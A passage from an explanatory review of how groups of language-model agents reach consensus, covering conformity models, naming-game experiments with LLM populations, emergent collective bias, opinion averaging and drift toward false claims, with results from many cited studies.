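Negative conformity means agents move away from the majority. With J = −0.5, T = 1 and no leaning, a lead of 0.4 for one answer would become a lead of about 0.2 for the other. Yet GPT-4.1 Nano groups came close to unanimity at low temperatures. If the negative estimates are right, conformity can't have caused this, and the likely cause is that each agent had a leaning and little noise.

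Other researchers have found that GPT models do follow majorities. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either, and let one agent at a time see all the others' choices and update its own. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, changed the opinion an agent saw from a single neighbor and measured how far the agent's own opinion moved. All five models moved toward the neighbor, by between 15% of the change (Claude Opus 4.8) and 43% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), with GPT-5.5 at 18%.

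Yang also found that conformity in one setting may not predict it in another. When six agents discussed a question in writing, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 converged, although these models had responded least to a single neighbor. DeepSeek groups stayed far apart. J is therefore best treated as a property of a model in a particular kind of discussion, so Okawa's negative estimates and the positive ones could both be correct.

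### A test from both sides

Starting groups on both sides helps separate conformity from leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to "globalism" and "nationalism". They showed an agent the opinions of the other 49, without their reasons or its own previous choice, and measured how often it chose each side at different values of m. Almost all the results fitted a tanh curve, which gave separate estimates of conformity and leaning.

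With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side. When 90% did, nearly every run stayed with it. But when the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting point.

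The equation predicts when a majority can hold out against its members' leaning. In the notation used here, J/T must be above 1 and |h|/J must be below

√(1 − T/J) − (T/J) · artanh √(1 − T/J)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At J/T = 2, the limit is about 0.27. Agents with a leaning that strong would choose their preferred side 74% of the time if the others were evenly split, yet a group that started almost unanimously on the other side could just about stay there.

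De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary with 20 random opinion pairs per model. They started ten runs for each pair with 95% of the agents on the disfavored side, and the boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed there from those where groups returned to the favored side. The share of all pairs that fell in the range where a group can get stuck was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For these pairs, knowing which answer the agents lean toward isn't enough to predict which one the group will settle on.

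### Temperature and group size in practice

Okawa treats sampling temperature as the T in the equation. If the two were the same, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce J/T to a fifth. But when De Marzo and colleagues repeated their measurements at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for two models and three opinion pairs, the curves were almost identical. One likely reason is that every prompt listed the agents in a new random order under new random names, so much of the noise came from the prompt rather than from token sampling. Wang (2026) similarly found in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* that a higher temperature changed the wording of answers but not how often agents chose a costlier option.

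These results suggest that raising the temperature is an unreliable way to keep a group from locking in to one answer. Temperatures above 0.5 could still have an effect, since De Marzo and colleagues measured only up to that point.

The effect of group size on conformity is also uncertain. In Okawa's version of the equation, J is an individual conformity parameter multiplied by the number of other agents each agent sees. If that parameter were 0.2 and T were 1, a group would cross the threshold once each agent saw more than five others.

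De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found the opposite trend for most models, with conformity weakening as groups grew. Agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) revisited this result and attributes it to how models read long lists. They recognize a majority of 75 to 25 in a list of any length, but miss slight majorities more often as the list gets longer.

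De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that in three newer models, conformity stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the leaning tended to weaken. The formula Φ(0.08√N) is based on both staying constant. If the leaning weakens as groups grow, chance will still matter at larger group sizes than the formula suggests.

### Drift without a threshold

A slight leaning can also lead to unanimity without any tipping point. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) defines an agent's position as its confidence that a claim is true, from 0 to 1. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence after reading another agent's view. The 73,080 exchanges covered true claims and popular misconceptions, such as the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory.

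In the editing model, agents always move to a point between existing positions. Dhayalkar's models sometimes moved beyond both their own view and the one they had read, or away from the other agent. Exchanges could therefore tend to raise the group's confidence a little instead of just averaging it. If each round added 0.01, a group that started at 0.30 would approach certainty after 70 rounds, and one that started at 0.10 would get there only 20 rounds later.

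Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the patterns measured in short exchanges, rather than having 10,000 models debate. For four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims regardless of how the agents were connected. But such a small drift would have little time to build up in a debate of seven rounds or fewer.

### What happens when models differ

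Okawa suggests mixing models to prevent biased consensus. At a temperature of 1.2, Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3) with groups that contained one of each. As Okawa varied the artificial leaning, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones.

Okawa interprets this as weaker consensus, but each value is an average of 20 runs. A run with three agents ends at 1 or −1 if all agree, and at 1/3 or −1/3 if they split two to one. An average of 0.2 could mean that all 20 runs were unanimous, 12 on one side and 8 on the other, or that all 20 split two to one, 16 in one direction and 4 in the other. Mixing models may therefore have reduced agreement, or only made its direction more random.

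The equation does explain how mixing agents with opposite leanings can prevent agreement. Suppose J = 1 and T = 0.5, and half the agents lean strongly one way (h = 0.5) while half lean equally strongly the other way. A small lead hardly affects agents with a firm preference, so each round multiplies it by only 0.84, compared with 2 when agents have no leaning. The lead fades, and about 88% of the agents in each half keep their own preference, so the group stays divided instead of reaching a biased consensus.

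*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) reports divisions of this kind in a naming game. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B that could remember recent rounds agreed on a label in all 18 runs, and ten copies of Yi-1.5-6B did so in 17 of 18. But some groups that mixed model families stayed divided even though agents from different families met often, because the agents saw the other family's label without adopting it.

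Okawa also mixed temperatures within a group of identical models. In the portfolio task, agents at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 had an average bias of 0.898, compared with 0.918 when all were at 1.5. In the judging task, bias fell from 0.895 to 0.876. Returns and judging accuracy also improved slightly, but the error ranges were wide enough that all four differences could be due to chance. Even if the reductions in bias are real, the groups remained heavily biased.

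Mixing models can cancel out a leaning only if the models lean in different directions. De Marzo and colleagues found that the leanings of most pairs of models were positively correlated across 100 topics, most strongly within a model family, so a mixed group may still start with a shared bias. Variety also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that the common belief that models improve by reading other models' answers, even worse ones, does not hold in debates.

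## When there is no right answer, do models choose by chance?

When two answers are equally good, any agreement must come from chance or from a tendency the agents share. The naming game can help tell these causes apart. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to study how a population can settle on one word for a thing when nobody is in charge.

In the classic game, each simulated agent keeps a list of words. The program picks two agents at random, and one says a word from its list to the other. If the listener has the word too, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list. The agents have no preference among the words, but they eventually all settle on the same one, and each word is equally likely to be chosen.

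### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models. In each run, the program repeatedly picks two of 24 copies of one model at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists up to five of its most recent rounds, with both players' letters and the points. The program shuffles the letters every time so that no letter benefits from its place in the list.

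Each agent reads a prompt describing a two-player game and says which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt doesn't mention the rest of the group, and agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement. Even so, groups of all four models tested settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed at about the same speed, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

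Some letters won far more often than others, and the favorites differed between models. If chance alone had decided the winner, each letter would have won about equally often. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter, they settled on A. They had overwhelmingly picked A in the first round too, so the outcome reflected an existing preference.

The runs with only two options are easier to interpret, because a fair lottery would split them about evenly. Ashery and colleagues repeated each of these games 40 times:

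| Model | Options | Result of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Q or M | M 40, Q 0 |
| Llama 3 | X or Y | X 40, Y 0 |
| Llama 3 | Alice or Bob | Alice 40, Bob 0 |
| Llama 3 | F or J | F 24, J 16 |
| Llama 3.1 | Q or M | M 40, Q 0 |
| Llama 2 | Q or M | M 36, Q 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Q or M | M 26, Q 14 |

Forty tosses of a fair coin split 24 to 16 or wider about 27% of the time, and 26 to 14 or wider about 8% of the time. A split of 36 to 4 or wider would occur about once in five million attempts. Ashery and colleagues count all these results as collective bias, but the one for F and J could easily be chance. It could also come from a moderate preference, since 40 runs are too few to distinguish a 50% chance of F from a 70% chance.

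### How unbiased agents produce a one-sided result

The clean sweeps for M are surprising because the agents showed no preference for it at the start. In 5,000 first-round choices, Llama 3 picked M 48.7% of the time, close enough to half to be chance. Using Llama 3.1 as an example, Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents react to their first few rounds.

In the first round, a Llama 3.1 agent picks M 50.8% of the time. In the second round, at least 95% of the time, it keeps its letter if the two agents matched and switches to its partner's letter if they didn't. It does this about equally for both letters, so the overall share of M is still near half, at 48.7%.

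Agents that have failed twice treat the two letters differently in the third round. An agent that played Q when its partner played M, then switched to M when its partner played Q, goes back to Q 45% of the time. An agent with the opposite history goes back to M 85% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would go back to its first letter equally often in both cases.

Across the eight most likely histories, M's share in the third round is 56.3%. From then on, agents that play M are more likely to find a match, and agents keep letters that match, so M spreads further.

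The agents therefore agree on M because they share a bias in how they respond to a mixed history. A first-round test can't detect this bias.

The bias might come from the extra training that developers usually give a model so that it follows instructions. Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't had this training, using two random strings of characters as the options. The agent picked one string 50.6% of the time in the first round and 63.0% in the second, so the bias can arise without the extra training.

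Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models were reproducing what they had learned about the game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* answers that such models would move toward a predetermined symbol whatever their partners played, whereas these agents adapt to their partners. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when they used random strings, which are unlikely to appear in any published account of the game, and when they reworded the prompts.

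Familiarity with the game could explain why agents try to match their partners. It explains less well why they favor M over Q, because the rules treat both letters alike. If training data did favor M, copies of one model would all share that preference, and their agreement would still come from bias.

### A table of choices for each model

Running thousands of live models is expensive, so *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, August 2026) simulates agents using a table of a model's probabilities. In a game where two players each choose one of two words, a round has four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can therefore have 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. The researchers put each memory into a prompt and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. A simulated agent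 looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with those probabilities.

The 2025 preprint of the study compared the tables with live models. The researchers sampled 1,000 live answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 for each of 64 memories of three rounds. The answers differed significantly from the table for four of the 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live agents also gave results close to the simulations in three games, two with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1. The results for very large groups depend on the tables alone.

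Flint and colleagues made tables for Phi-4, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with eleven word pairs for each model. They chose pairs on which language models are known to show social bias, such as "man" and "woman", so the biases they found may be larger than for arbitrary pairs. They then simulated 1,000 games of 24 agents each for every model and pair.

Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. The following pairs show all three for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1:

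| Effect | Options | Preference before play | Word the group favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | American or Mexican | Mexican | Mexican, more strongly |
| Induced | White or African | None | African |
| Reversed | straight or gay | straight | gay |

In the classic naming game, a group exaggerates any fixed preference its agents have, but it never creates or reverses one. Language models can do both because their preference changes with what they remember. An agent's first choice soon makes up only a small part of its memory, and its later choices depend on how it reacts to matches and mismatches.

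These reactions differ between models. With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same preference before play, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups favored "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favored "his". For each pair of words, Llama groups ended on the same word in almost every run, while GPT-4o groups were only mildly biased. Even with the same question and rules, whether 24 agents reach a biased or a nearly arbitrary agreement depends on the model they run.

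### Larger groups leave less to chance

For every model and pair, the favored word won more often as the group grew. Flint and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations at each of four sizes for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African":

| Agents | Probability that "African" wins | Probability that "White" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
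| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These agents had no preference before play. With three agents, the choice of word is fairly close to a coin toss, while groups of 1,000 always agree on the same word. The figures are close to the curve Φ(0.2√N), which gives 0.64, 0.74, 0.98 and 1.00 and has the same form as the group-size formula for the tanh model.

In a small group, a word that happens to match a few times soon fills most agents' memories, and the group agrees on it before the agents' shared reactions have had much effect. In a large group, early luck mostly averages out, and those reactions have time to decide the result. This also explains why some reversals need a minimum number of agents. Llama agents prefer "straight" in their first round, and groups of up to five still tend to settle on it, but groups of six or more favor "gay".

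The group size at which chance stops affecting the outcome varies widely. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" settle on the same word in every run, while QwQ agents choosing between "Black" and "White" sometimes settle on the less favored word even in groups of nearly 10,000.

Because real discussions involve more than exchanging single words, Flint and colleagues also ran a version in which agents add a brief reason to each choice and their partners remember it. Neutral agents still developed a bias, and the bias was still stronger in larger groups, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur. Both versions reward agents for matching their partners, which debates usually don't do, so agents may agree more easily in these games than in debates.

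### Where a very large group must end up

To explain why large groups are so predictable, Flint and colleagues wrote down what would happen in an infinitely large one. They track the share of agents that have each possible memory:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and dx_k/dt is how fast that share changes. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. Suppose 20% of agents have memory i, 30% have memory j, and P_k(i, j) = 0.5. Then agents with memory i that meet agents with memory j add 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the rate at which agents arrive at k. The double sum adds up all such arrivals, and −x_k subtracts the agents that leave k when they play again.

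This is called a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the average of the whole population. It has no randomness, so groups that start from the same point always follow the same path. In most cases, every agent's memory ends up filled with the same word.

An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. On the hill described earlier, the left valley's basin is every place from which a ball rolls into that valley. Every naming game starts with empty memories. If that starting point lies in the basin of "African", an infinitely large group must settle on "African", but in a group of three, a few chance matches can move the agents into the other basin.

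Flint and colleagues also calculated whether a group that already agrees on a word would return to that word after a small disturbance. In the preprint's results, GPT-4o groups would return to both "White" and "African". A large GPT-4o group would therefore keep "White" if it started there, even though it would never reach "White" from empty memories. For Llama, agreement on "White" is unstable, so even the smallest disturbance would lead the group away from it.

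Ashery and colleagues saw the same instability in live models. They filled the memories of 24 Llama 3.1 agents with successful rounds of Q, and the group still switched to M by itself. In other groups, they tested how stable agreement on a letter was by adding agents that always played the other letter. With Llama 2, it took 16 such agents to overturn agreement on M but only 11 for Q. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it took five in either direction, which fits that model's fairly even split of 26 to 14.

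For a few word pairs, the equation predicts no agreement. With "less" and "more", Llama agents switch away from either word once everyone uses it, so large groups keep using both.

### Agents that can see the whole group

Group size has a different effect in the experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, where most models can no longer agree once the group is large enough. Their agents see everyone else's current choice but have no memory and earn no points.

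To measure conformity without a bias toward either option, the researchers named the options k and z and swapped the names with 50% probability at every step. A preference for the letter k then helps both options equally, so by design, chance decides which one wins. The method works only for slight preferences. When the options were named "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping could not cancel it.

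Only J/T, which the researchers call the majority force, remains in the tanh model. Once a group passes a critical size, this force is too weak to bring all its members to the same side.

The time needed to agree grows only logarithmically with the number of agents up to this critical size, but exponentially beyond it. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents had not agreed after an average of ten updates each, so the program split them into two groups by opinion and let each group try again. It kept splitting the groups until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

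*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* traces this limit to the way models read long lists. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already tested that explanation by asking the same models which of two letters was more common in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo follows majorities far less than GPT-4o in the group experiment, but it did slightly better on this test, getting 80% of nearly even lists of 501 letters right. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the prompt matters.

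But their figures don't rule out a reading problem. As the lists grew from 51 to 501 letters, accuracy fell by about six points for both GPT-4o and Llama 3, which have low critical sizes, and rose by about ten points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed no critical size up to 1,000 agents.

In the naming game, an agent reads at most five past rounds, whether the group has 24 members or 10,000. Those rounds are a small sample of the group's choices, and following the majority in a small sample can enlarge a lead. Suppose 60% of agents use M and each agent adopts the letter that most of its last five partners used. On average, 68% would then choose M, followed by 81% and 95% in the next two rounds. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the group.

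The two experiments also differ in whether agents have a memory and whether they are rewarded for matching, so the amount each agent sees may not fully explain the different results. A longer list also doesn't always weaken conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested newer models in which it did not.

### Agents that meet only their neighbors

In the games described so far, any agent can meet or see any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert limited which agents could meet. They tested 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, each of which connected every agent to three others. The agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. In 2,000 first-round choices, the model showed no preference for any letter.

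Four of the networks were decentralized, which here means that any two agents were a few steps apart and an agent's neighbors were rarely connected to each other. The other four, which the researchers call centralized, had longer paths between agents or tight clusters joined by a few bridging agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory 18 times, with 1,600 meetings in each run.

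By the end, neighbors chose the same letter most of the time, but the whole group often failed to agree. After about 200 meetings, a typical run had at most three letters left, but only a minority of runs had reached a single letter. More letters remained in the centralized networks because each cluster could settle on a letter independently.

Neighbors can therefore match in most meetings while the network as a whole stays divided. In centralized networks where agents remembered two meetings, agents matched in 94% of their final meetings, even though more letters remained in use there than in decentralized networks. Bridging agents matched less often than others because their neighbors used different letters from one another.

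Longer memories left more letters in use in both kinds of network, but their effect on speed depended on the network. The researchers measured how many meetings passed before the number of letters settled at its final level:

| Network | Memory of 2 meetings | Memory of 10 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 | 615 |
| Centralized | 926 | 190 |

In a decentralized network, a long memory slows agents down because it preserves outdated choices. In a cluster, it helps an agent commit to a letter because the same few neighbors keep playing it. The low figure of 190 means that clusters quickly settled on their letters, often different ones, not that the whole network agreed.

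These divided networks are good evidence that chance plays a part. The agents were identical and had the same instructions, yet different parts of one network settled on different letters. If the agents had shared a strong preference for one letter, it would probably have won everywhere. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert count how many letters survive, so they can't tell from this whether a weaker preference makes some letters win more often over many runs.

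The researchers also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. One predicts the partner's next letter from the letters that recent partners played, and the other repeats the letter that has earned the most points. The first rule fitted better at every memory length, so the agents behaved as if they were choosing based on what their recent partners had played.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the agents' memories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to see whether other models react the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 94.2%. A group that mixed the three might therefore behave much like a group of copies of one model, but none of the naming games in this section included such a group. In Saab and Abdallah's game, some mixed groups stayed divided.

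## What decides where a discussion ends: the starting views, chance or the model?

Agents in a discussion exchange opinions and reasons, whereas the words they exchanged in the naming games carried no argument. The model also often leans one way on the subject already. A group may end up against Bitcoin because most of its agents started out against it, because a few chance replies swayed the discussion, or because the model leans against Bitcoin whatever views the agents start with.

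Running a discussion repeatedly from the same starting views shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Researchers then vary the starting views to separate their effect from the model's. If the final view changes with them, the starting views matter, and if every group still reaches the same final view, the model determines the outcome.

### Averaging the first views

The simplest theory of discussion leaves everything to the starting views. In DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent replaces its view in every round with a weighted average of its own view and those it hears:

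x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is agent j's view in round t, and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose two agents discuss Bitcoin on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for). A stubborn agent starts at 0.9 and gives its own view a weight of 80% each round. An open-minded one starts at 0.3 and gives its own view 60%. After one round they are at 0.78 and 0.54, after two at 0.73 and 0.64, and eventually both reach 0.70. The stubborn agent's first view counts for two thirds of the result and the other agent's for one third. In a larger group, an agent's share depends on how much weight the others give it, directly or through agents in between.

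The gap between the two agents shrinks to 40% of its previous size every round. In a larger group, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights sets this rate. This eigenvalue is usually lower when more agents hear one another, so they agree faster. As in the editing model, the range of views can never widen, so these two agents could not have ended at 0.95.

A group of copies that followed this averaging rule could still reach an arbitrary consensus, because the copies' first views differ only by chance. If ten copies each start at 0 or 1 with equal probability and have equal weight, the final view is typically about 0.16 above or below 0.5. Unlike the tanh model, averaging does not enlarge a lead, so larger groups would end closer to 0.5.

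### Discussions of Bitcoin and veganism

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this theory with groups of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents sent short written statements to their neighbors in a network for 80 rounds. The eight topics included Bitcoin, euthanasia, gene editing and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. An opening prompt told each agent to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic, and later prompts told it to give its own view a weight of 80% or 60%. A separate model scored every statement, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

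In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the agents' views converged, with their standard deviation falling from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The number of rounds it took to halve the disagreement closely followed the theory's formula, which is based on the second eigenvalue.

DeGroot averaging did not reliably predict where the agents converged. It was right 32% of the time when the options were "for", "neutral" and "against", about the same as guessing (33%), and 60% of the time when the options were only "for" and "against".

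This comparison is a weak test of whether starting views matter, because most groups started with nearly the same average view. With 20 agents assigned at random to the three stances, a group's starting average is usually within about 0.1 of the middle, so DeGroot averaging predicts a neutral outcome almost every time. The 32% may therefore mostly reflect how many agents ended up neutral.

Yazici and colleagues also ran 150 discussions that began with a large majority on one side, which is a better test. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started in favor could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted toward support instead. The starting majority still had some effect, since Bitcoin groups that began in favor did not always end up in the same place as those that began opposed.

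Some of this drift may occur because agents stop playing their assigned roles. Only the opening prompt included the instruction to be a "true Bitcoin lover"; the prompts in later rounds mentioned stubbornness or open-mindedness but no stance. An agent that gradually returned to the model's usual opinion would look as if the discussion had persuaded it.

### Starting the same discussion high and low

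Yang turned the comparison of different starts into a measurement. Agents gave their opinions as numbers from 0 to 100, and Yang started groups at different averages and recorded where each one finished. If the model pulls the group toward an answer p of its own, the result should be

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

where κ is the share of the outcome that comes from the model. Suppose a group starts at 80, the model's own answer is 20 and κ is 0.25. The group then ends at 65. On a graph of final against starting averages, the slope is 1 − κ, so a slope of 1 means that the start decides and a slope of 0 means that the model does.

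On debatable claims about remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, the starting views almost entirely decided where discussions ended. Groups running DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash finished within two points of their starting average. But the model mattered on the claim that the Earth is flat. Belief in it fell by an average of 46 points in Claude and GPT-5.5 groups, to almost none, and by 18 points in DeepSeek groups, while it hardly changed in Gemini groups.

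A group that falls toward 0 might only be running into the end of the scale. Yang therefore added three facts with answers further inside it, and started groups at both low and high values. The table gives the slope for each model:

| Model | Earth's surface covered by water (71%) | Water in the human body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
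| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups reached the right figure whether they started above or below it. Yang calls such a result an artifact, because each agent would have given that figure on its own and the discussion added nothing. The groups still agreed on the truth, since their answer changed with the facts. Gemini groups mostly agreed on their starting average, whether or not it was right.

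Yang used this test to re-examine the 2023 conclusion by Chuang and colleagues that language models inherently tend to agree on accurate answers. According to Yang, that conclusion conflates averaging on debatable claims with a pull toward the model's own answer on settled facts, and this pull also depends on the model.

Yazici and colleagues found drift on debatable topics, while Yang found almost none. The two studies used different models and different forms of discussion. An agent that sees only numbers can do little but average them, but it can assess a written argument. When Yang replaced a neighbor's number with a written argument, GPT-5.5's response rose from 18% to 35% of the change in the neighbor's opinion, while DeepSeek's fell from 43% to 27%. Responses measured when agents exchange numbers may therefore not apply when they debate in prose.

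### A pull beyond every starting view

A pull from the model can also take a group outside the range of its first views, which averaging rules out. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add to DeGroot averaging a fixed "anchor" for each agent, which stands for the model's own belief:

change in view = α × (neighbor − self) + β × (anchor − self)

Suppose an agent is at 0.4, its neighbor is at 0.5, its anchor is at 0.9, and α and β are both 0.3. The neighbor adds 0.03 and the anchor adds 0.15, so the agent moves to 0.58, above both its own earlier view and its neighbor's.

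Pokharel and Dantu had three agents diagnose a disease from its symptoms over five rounds, with each agent seeing one other agent's answer. They used ten diseases and three open models, and ran every case three times. To check that the anchors did more than fit past data, they estimated them from two runs and used them to predict the third.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes of view, compared with about 5% for averaging. For Qwen3-32B, the anchors explained 8% and averaging explained 10%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on the anchors were worse than assuming the average change each time. There were only three runs per disease, but the results suggest that some models pull discussions strongly toward an answer of their own and others hardly do.

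### The drift in a single exchange

Dhayalkar measured the model's pull in single exchanges before testing whole groups. In each exchange, the model receives a chat in which it appears to have already rated a claim, for example at 35%. A new message gives another participant's estimate, for example 80%, and requests an updated two-digit percentage. To avoid sampling noise, Dhayalkar calculated the average answer from the probabilities of the digits instead of drawing one answer at random.

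Dhayalkar tested eight models on 45 claims, of which a third were true, a third were popular myths and a third were uncertain. For each claim, Dhayalkar combined seven starting ratings with seven estimates by the other participant and four ways of wording the message. Including a control in which the message only asked the model to reconsider, this made 9,135 measurements per model.

If two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 influence each other equally, their average stays at 0.5. Any change in a pair's average is therefore drift. The table shows how much it changed per exchange:

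| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in true and false claims by about the same amount, so their drift is a tendency to agree with anything. Llama became clearly more confident in true claims and clearly less confident in false ones.

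Dhayalkar then studied groups in two ways. The first used 80 groups of 12 real agents for each model, and each group talked for eight rounds. The second used the simulated populations of 10,000 agents, in which each agent met one random neighbor per round for 30 rounds. Both used only four of the claims. One was true (water expands when it freezes), two were false (the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and humans use only 10% of their brains) and one was uncertain.

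In the simulations, a group's starting average had almost no influence on its final average for the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, where the slope of the final average on the starting average was close to zero. The start had some influence for Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral and the two Gemma models, with slopes between 0.17 and 0.49. Although their slopes were similar, the small Qwen groups became confident in every claim, while the Llama groups' averages rose on the true claim and fell on the false ones.

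Simulated groups of four models became confident in the false claims: Qwen2.5 7B (in 83% of runs), Gemma 3 4B (in 88%) and the two smallest Qwen models. The real groups of 12 moved in the same direction, finishing with an average confidence in the false claims of 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.47 for Mistral, 0.35 for Gemma 2 and 0.14 for Llama. Qwen2.5 3B groups also rejected the false claims, but their confidence in the true claim ended below 0.5 too.

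The average drift doesn't fully predict these outcomes. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly downward on false claims in the table, yet their groups moved up. The table averages over 15 myths and every combination of ratings. The groups discussed only two myths, and may have spent most of their time in a part of the scale where the drift was upward. Two myths are also too few to tell how often a model's groups would accept false claims in general. The results don't carry over to much larger models, such as the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents that rejected a flat Earth from every starting point.

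### Wording and connections

Messages in Dhayalkar's exchanges gave the same number in neutral, confident, hesitant or long-winded words, and the wording alone changed where simulated groups ended. Qwen2.5 7B groups finished with an average confidence of 0.76 across the four claims when messages were neutral, and 0.48 when messages were confident and began "I'm certain about this one". For seven of the eight models, confident messages left the group less confident in the claims than neutral messages did.

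A moderator's instructions can also affect the outcome. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of contrarian gpt-oss-20b agents debated 100 topics and finished closer together when the moderator's role was to build consensus than when it was neutral.

The network had little effect on the final view. In Dhayalkar's real groups, changing who could hear whom moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Yazici and colleagues similarly found that the network affected how fast agents agreed but not what they agreed on.

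Whether a group agrees is a separate question from where its average view ends up. When Dhayalkar fixed 10% of the simulated agents at a confidence of 0.95, the average view moved by at most 0.15, but the share of Llama runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. In the naming games, too, the shape of the network affected how many letters survived.

### Running the same debate fifty times

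Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeating a debate with the same starting views. In *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama agents fixed opening positions on choices with no right answer, such as left hand or right hand. They ran each debate for 40 rounds and typically repeated it 50 times.

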